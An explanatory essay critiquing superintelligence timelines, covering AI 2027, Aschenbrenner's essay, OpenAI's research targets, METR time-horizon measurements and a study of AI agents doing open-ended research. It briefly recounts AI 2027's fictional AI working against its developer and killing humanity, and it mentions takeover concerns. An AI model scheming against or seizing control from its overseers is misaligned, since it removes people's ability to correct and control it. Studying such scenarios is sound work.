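# Objections to optimistic timelines and adoption assumptions in superintelligence roadmaps

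## What the roadmaps predict and the steps they depend on

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but forecasters and AI companies have published roadmaps that give dates for it or for the steps that would lead to it. In a typical roadmap, AI systems take over the work of AI research within a few years, the research speeds up, the resulting systems outperform human experts in every field, and the economy changes radically soon afterwards.

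Some critics doubt that AI will become as capable as the roadmaps predict, as soon as they predict. Others accept rapid gains in capability but doubt that firms, hospitals, courts and ministries will change nearly as fast. These objections have to be judged on different evidence. An AI that proves a famous theorem is evidence of what AI can do, but not of how long an insurer will take to rewrite its claims procedures.

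### A scenario, an essay and a company target

The best-known roadmap, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a month-by-month story of the arrival of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 forecast had held up well. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's text for general readers.

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that represents the leading AI laboratory. In 2025 its AI agents are useful but unreliable. By early 2026 they make its research on algorithms 50% faster, and late that year a cheap model throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil. China steals the next model in February 2027. OpenBrain automates coding in March, and by late summer it is running hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Its safety team then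 finds signs that the AI is working against the company, a memo leaks to the press, and a committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending it continues, and the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon once it has enough robots. In the other, the company returns to a design that people can monitor, and a small committee ends up in charge of an obedient superintelligence. In both endings, superintelligence is at most months away by the end of 2027. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, puts the automation of most of the economy at about 2029.

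*AI 2027* is meant as a forecast and doesn't recommend either ending. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought was most likely on the big points, such as timing and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. They also warned that from 2027 onwards, events might run up to about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes.

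An older roadmap, now mainly of historical interest, extrapolates past trends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Axios's summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called it useful but noted how much of it was speculation and projection. According to an abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. A gain of that sort, plus the step from chatbots to agents, had raised models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He argued that another such jump made artificial general intelligence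 (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive work) "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research.

OpenAI's roadmap sets deadlines for AI systems that do research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave the month as March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had reached the intern-level goal, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system is also meant to work under human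 supervision. In that announcement, OpenAI gave no date for superintelligence and wrote that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue.

### The five steps

Put together, the roadmaps describe one chain.

1. Capability trends continue: models go on handling longer and harder tasks.
2. AI automates AI research. AI then does the research that produces better AI, which does the next round faster, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.
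3. The result surpasses human experts in every field, including fields far from computing.
4. Products built on it spread quickly.
5. The economy and society change within years.

OpenAI's target stops at the second step. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, continues to the fifth, but the team's calculations do not. The team's later forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), centres on the automation of AI software research. The team describes its translation from research skill to general capability as very rough, and leaves the automation of the wider economy out of the equations.

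The predicted date for the fifth step depends on all five. Delays add up, so if each step takes a year longer than predicted, the economy changes five years late. The probabilities also compound. As an illustration, if each step has an 80% chance of happening on schedule once the one before it has, the chance that all five do is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. At 90% a step, it is about 59%. This arithmetic is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and lowering the probability of each. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps happened on schedule, and proponents would put some of them very high because they expect a superintelligence to be good at getting products built and used. AI might also transform the economy without ever surpassing every expert, but that route would need its own dates.

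The fourth step has four stages. *Invention* is the development of a new AI method, such as a new way of training models to read scans. *Innovation* is a product built on that method, such as a licensed tool for radiologists. *Adoption* is a user's or a firm's decision to use the product, as when one hospital chooses to rely on the tool. *Diffusion* is the spread of that use through society, and it has happened when most hospitals work that way. Laboratories control the first stage and much of the second. Kokotajlo and his co-authors include some obstacles to adoption in their story. In late 2026 the Pentagon wants OpenBrain's systems, but procurement rules slow it down. Such obstacles play a much smaller part after July 2027, when a cheap model reaches the public and the hiring of programmers nearly stops.

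### From a coding AI to superintelligence

*AI 2027* places several milestones between today's agents and superintelligence. The dates below come from the scenario's "race" ending. The last column, taken from the scenario's summary, gives the speed of algorithmic research as a multiple of its speed without AI.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the scenario | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | March 2027 | 4x |
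| Superhuman AI researcher | A lab would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | August 2027 | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250x |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None given | None given |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2027 | 2,000x |

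The wording for the automated coder comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In 2025 the scenario instead used a "superhuman coder", a stricter requirement because the system also had to be much faster and cheaper than the best engineer. A researcher differs from a coder mainly in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results.

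"Vastly better" has a definition as well. AI Futures Project measures ability in standard deviations above the median researcher at a leading lab, and requires the gap between the AI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median:

s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × [s(best) − s(median)]

The AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median colleague, the AI must be nine above. The team defines superintelligence by the same two-to-one rule, applied to virtually all cognitive work and with the median professional as the baseline. Its practical test for top-expert-dominating AI is whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The test covers only what the system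 could do, so an economy might contain such a system and still employ most of the people in those jobs.

The research speed multiples cover only algorithmic progress. Computing power, the other main source of progress, grows at its normal rate. So when the multiple reaches ten in the story's June 2027, AI progress as a whole is only about five times faster than before.

### Why the most likely year can come before the median

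Much of the public argument about *AI 2027* has been about the year in its title. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year, in which a milestone is most likely to arrive, from the median, the date by which there is a 50% chance that it has arrived. Newspapers had conflated the two.

The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail on one side. Forecasts of this kind nearly always do, because AI could arrive decades from now but can't arrive in the past. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over the rest of the century. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder was even more lopsided, with a 10% chance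 by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was its authors' modal year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when drafting began, and Alexander admitted that moving the story to a later year would have been annoying. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Some readers have still found the choice of year misleading, and the title does reach more people than a note about percentiles.

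By January 2026 the medians had moved later, to the end of 2030 for Kokotajlo and the start of 2035 for Lifland. The team attributed this more to fixes to its model than to new evidence, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. Several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median, which exaggerated the delay. By November the forecasts had moved earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Forecasters at the upper end of that range now have medians before 2028.

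So a critic who argued in 2025 that superintelligence would probably not come in 2027 was agreeing with the authors, and would have had to dispute the odds they gave to disagree with them.

### Who disagrees, and about what

The proponents, meaning people who think the dates are roughly right, include many enthusiastic AI executives. They also include Lifland and his colleagues, who want a pause in frontier development because they believe their own forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) surveys this camp in November 2026. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and also wants a pause.

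Other critics doubt the capability dates, a common reaction to Aschenbrenner in 2024. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Lee (2024), in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, expected no intelligence explosion this decade, and perhaps none ever. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave much later dates, with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Some confident predictions of slow progress have already proved wrong. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

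A third view is that AI capabilities will advance quickly but their effects will come slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They give the example of drug development, where AI may well find candidates sooner but clinical trials still take years.

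Kapoor and colleagues chart the disagreement along two axes, how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks downstream of the technology. A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process however fast the others become. People who are high on the first axis and low on the second hold what Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. They find many AI chief executives in this group, and also some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology because they too assume that capability decides everything. People in the opposite corner, low on the first axis and high on the second, treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both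 axes and complain that few others share their position.

The chart is useful, but its makers hold one of the positions it shows, and *AI 2027* would not describe its own view as "determinism". Its scenario includes many bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed, but its research on algorithms goes only four times faster. Those limits are inside the laboratory, however, and the chart concerns the ones outside it. The two sides do disagree about those outside limits. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explicitly rejects the thesis that advanced AI, once it exists, will be slow to diffuse.

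The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), divides the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: imminent recursive self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation. Each combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments challenge only the views about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than the roadmaps predict, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and social change more gradual, but he doesn't think this shows that AI is heading somewhere else. He also knows of no argument that rules out the fast version. On his account, a sceptic who wins the argument about 2027 still has to plan for the same destination, and for the possibility of having been wrong about the date.

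## Extrapolating capability trends to a date

The first step in the roadmaps' argument is that the length and difficulty of tasks AI can handle will keep growing at roughly the recent pace. To turn that trend into a date, a forecaster needs a scale for capability, a growth rate, and a level at which AI counts as able to do the job in question. Many forecasters take the scale and the growth rate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's scale is the time horizon, the length of tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

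### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times skilled professionals on a set of tasks and defines each task's length as the average time of those who succeeded. The professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used two existing collections of software and machine-learning tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, along with 66 new short tasks. One task, speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours.

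AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Their success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the fall:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and k separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The much shorter 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Those two points make k about 0.8, which implies that GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

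METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in that time, because its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and on knowing the code already. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever a professional does in two hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours.

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic vertical axis. The points fall close to a straight line, which means the horizons have doubled at a steady rate. The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. If the trend held and carried over to real work, within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

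### METR's figures for November 2026

The pace did pick up. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), a rate that multiplies them by ten in a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, or a little over three eight-hour days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

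The full title of the November report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that long tasks are expensive to build and time. The January set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) noted in March that about 230 tasks had to cover a range from one second to more than 20 hours, and that none was longer than 30 hours. It named task selection as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of statistical method.

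Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, the data hardly constrain the curve at long task lengths. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November set has longer tasks, but the human times are again mostly estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR also added open-ended tasks that people have to grade, but only a few, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

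A new set of tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. The January revision cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The November figures don't continue the old trend either. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, February's estimate of 12 hours would have grown to more than 70 hours by late November, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would have grown to about 33. Both are above METR's figure of 27 hours, which comes from harder tasks.

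Errors of this kind affect a forecast less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times instead of exact ones, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that changes the forecast date by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks had attracted stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

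### From a growth rate to a date

With a constant doubling time, the calculation is one line:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

If the current horizon is 27 hours and the target is a work-month of 167 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 6.2, or 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI reaches the target in about nine and a half months, in September 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it takes about 18 months, until the middle of 2028. The table also includes a target of a work-year, or 2,000 hours, and a third curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

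| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | 3.6 months at first, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months | 8.7 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months | 17 months |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | Never | 36 months |

The last column differs because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92 and so on. An infinite number of these doublings takes 3.6 / 0.1, or 36 months, so on that curve AI can do tasks of any length by November 2029. If each doubling were 20% shorter than the last, that date would be 18 months away, and if each were 5% shorter, it would be 72 months away. The choice of curve hardly changes the date for work-month tasks, but it determines the date for tasks much longer than a work-year.

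All of this assumes that a doubling means the same thing at every length. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another, so they give no sound scale for measuring growth rates or acceleration. METR's use of human time only partly solves this problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, may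 have come from crossing this easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty did rise almost evenly with the logarithm of human time. This mildly supports the plain exponential, but gives no sign, at least up to the lengths METR had tasks for, that doublings get easier as tasks get longer.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* relied partly on a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast after working through its written explanation and roughly 300 lines of code.

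The forecast's time-horizon method started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Eli Lifland set the horizon required for a superhuman coder at ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, set it at a month and a half. Each gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and about the same to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A further calculation moved the predicted date earlier by assuming that AI would speed up research before then.

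titotal found the case for the faster curve thin. The authors had suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and that this would tilt the trend upwards. titotal pointed out that it does the opposite. If an older model waited seven months for release and a newer one waited one month, the two were developed further apart than their release dates suggest, and real progress was slower. The authors had also argued that a person who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is a bigger jump. titotal doubted this even for people. An amateur with tutorials can get through a week's job, but a year's job may take someone with years of experience, and an AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The speed-up since 2024 was real, but it rested on a few data points and was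 equally consistent with a one-time move to a faster exponential.

The sharpest criticism was mathematical. Written as a formula, with t in months, the forecast's central curve is

H(t) = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

The denominator reaches zero after 45 months, whatever the numerator is. An AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if the threshold were a trillion years. A Reddit user tested this by changing the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. Beyond 45 months, the formula returns complex numbers. titotal conceded that a curve can be a fair approximation for a while even if it later breaks down, and that the simulation switched to another method once it reached the coding threshold. But the date then depends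 almost entirely on the doubling time and the 10%. The original code treated the 10% as exactly known, along with the starting horizon, for which METR gives wide error bars.

titotal also found places where the written explanation misdescribed what the code did. Even the branch labelled "exponential" wasn't a plain exponential in the final simulation, because the program applied the research speed-up to it as well. And "superexponential" names a whole family of curves. Many of its members fit the same few points and part company afterwards, so a good fit was no argument for this one.

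*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has since tested that last point. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and scored each on how well it predicted later data, mainly over the following six months. For METR's horizons and two other measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with one line for older models and another, two to three times steeper, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pair describes a single change of pace with no further acceleration, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The data up to April 2026 therefore supported both titotal's complaint that the shape was underdetermined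 and the authors' belief that something had sped up.

### What the authors defended and what they changed

Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors, disagreed with much of the reasoning and accepted some of the criticism. He agreed to delete the argument about release delays and to correct parts of the write-up. A June 2025 revision of the model allowed for uncertainty in how quickly doubling times shorten. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

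The forecast kept its main argument for a faster-than-exponential curve, which is that AI will at some point outperform people at tasks of every length, making its time horizon infinite. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend has to bend upwards somewhere. Anyone who expects such an AI would find this logic hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish when the trend will bend or how sharply. METR's researchers had seen the same difficulty. In the online discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one co-author explained that they had left out a superexponential forecast as too speculative, because nobody could tell from the data whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% faster.

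The largest correction came in December 2025, when the forecasters replaced their own model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. The forecasters attributed most of the shift to the old model's overestimate of how much research would speed up before coding is fully automated.

### The replacement, and two more ways to set the threshold

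The December model still starts from METR's trend, but it now relates the time horizon to "effective compute" rather than to calendar time alone. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The curve bends down if shortages of chips, investment or new researchers slow the growth of effective compute, and it bends up if AI speeds up research. A separate setting controls whether successive doublings get easier, and users who don't think they do can choose an ordinary exponential or something slower.

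In the simulation's three stages, AI first automates coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without them. Some runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power arrives. The difference depends largely on whether the AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

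Lifland and his coauthors acknowledged that only some of the model's numbers come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland put his own median for the arrival of the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. The setting for how much easier each doubling gets still has the large effect that titotal had complained about, since plausible values can move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2050.

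In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or "whether any finite value would". Lifland had put the required horizon at ten years and Jurkovic at a month and a half, which differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that disagreement alone shifts the forecast date by almost two years.

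They therefore added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates (uplift − 1). Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the threshold were 32, as in the full model, the date would be less than four months later. The method's main attraction is that forecasters who disagree about the threshold still get similar dates.

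The weak point is the estimate of present uplift. A METR experiment had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 the average answer was 4, though people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between these. With his other numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 puts the automated coder 33 months away, and an uplift of 4 puts it 13 months away. The five-month doubling time also relies on staff surveys, in which reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time because the latest model was above trend and colleagues he respects thought the real pace was slower.

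Revenue is the other new measure. The team had described a simple revenue extrapolation in December 2025, when the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and their revenue was growing about fourfold annually. If that growth rate held, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The team noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off, and that no particular level of revenue obviously marks the arrival of general AI. The August version uses revenue to help estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

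Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement gives some reassurance against a gross error in any one of them. But all three feed into the same larger model, and the same few people choose the settings, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

### The criticisms after another fast year

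Forecasters who expected the trend to slow have not done well so far. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, faster than the historical rate but well short of the jump to eight-hour horizons that had seemed possible. Another LessWrong commenter took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow from tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing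 power on reinforcement learning. In November growth was still tenfold a year, though the prediction also covers 2027.

Even so, the 2025 model predicted faster growth than METR measured. On the model's central settings, the doubling time falls by a tenth of a month every month and should have reached about 2.5 months by November 2026, but METR's figure was 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the model used 80% horizons and METR has changed its tasks, but a fast exponential fits the record at least as well as a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI's growing contribution to research could still produce the acceleration the model predicted.

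titotal's objections to the code, the fixed parameters and the irrelevant starting point were sound, and they applied to a particular model that its authors have since replaced. They showed that the forecast had poor support. They were never evidence that AI would develop slowly, and anyone who took them that way in 2025 would have been surprised by 2026.

The dispute about the curve's shape also matters less now for the near term. With a doubling every 3.6 months, ordinary exponential growth takes the 50% horizon from 27 hours to Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half by November 2027, and to Lifland's threshold of ten years by September 2029. Both thresholds were for 80% success, which adds about nine months to each date if the 80% horizon lags as far behind the 50% horizon as it did for GPT-5. Forecasters no longer need a superexponential curve to get dates around the end of the decade,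 provided that the present pace holds for another three years.

More data points on METR's chart won't settle which threshold to use. A horizon of 250 hours on self-contained tasks with checkable answers might be enough to replace a laboratory's programmers, or it might leave them with all the work that nobody can specify in advance. There are already signs of a large gap between performance on such tasks and on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

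## From test scores to open-ended work

METR's time horizons come mostly from *verifiable tasks*, whose results a computer can easily check, for example by running tests on a program. Much valuable work is *open-ended*, with no quick way to test whether a company has chosen the right product or whether a question deserves a year of a scientist's work. Critics object that the roadmaps measure progress on verifiable tasks and assume open-ended work will follow on much the same schedule.

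METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In follow-up research, it found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons. The dispute is therefore about how far AI performance on open-ended work lags behind test scores, and whether that gap is growing.

### Why verifiable tasks are ahead

Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each attempt needs a score. A computer can score millions of attempts at a programming problem, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good one, and experts may still disagree.

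Test designers also need scores, so they tend to choose the same kinds of task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. Some platforms are used for both testing and training. Rising scores may therefore reflect practice on similar tasks more than general ability. Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. An agent may fail because a CAPTCHA blocks it, and few evaluators can spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks.

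Easy checking also helps after training, while the AI is working. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), describes how an AI can write its own tests for a software project and then work against them for a very long time, finding and fixing its mistakes. A bad early decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt thinks performance drops most sharply when the AI can't check its own work, even if its developers could check such work during training. He thinks the further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check is smaller.

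People often confuse an AI's time horizon with its reliability. A 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI fails half the time. On the curve METR fitted for GPT-5, the 90% horizon is only about a fifteenth as long. With the same slope, an AI that completes half of the tasks that take a person a month of work would succeed nine times in ten only on tasks of about 11 hours or less.

Checking can make up for much of this unreliability. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If it can recognise a correct result, five attempts will give it one about 97% of the time. If nobody can tell good results from bad, the extra attempts don't help. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the example shows why the same error rate matters more in open-ended work, where results are harder to check.

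### Two unpublished papers and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended work directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call a shadow evaluation, an AI agent receives the main question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have seen the answer in training and can't look it up online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

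The study, published in August 2026, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits, then measure and control those traits by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The paper's goal was an alarm that would go off when such a model had become materially less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the right answers.

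Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a software framework that lets a model use tools and work for days. Each agent had $3,000 in model credits, a separate budget for graphics processors, access to the open web and six days, including a one-day extension. It could send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept").

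The agents did well at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in OpenClaw. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors also found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

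Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the agents' subsequent work. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. The TabPFN agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found none that worked and argued that none could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

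The agents were also uncreative in dealing with criticism. An AI reviewer built into the setup never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. They also didn't backtrack when an approach had failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, dismissed all of them within 14 hours, and stayed with its negative result for the remaining 100 or so hours.

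The agents also managed time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Finally, they drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

The team read the logs and found no significant attempt to disguise or invent results, so cheating was not the problem. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them.

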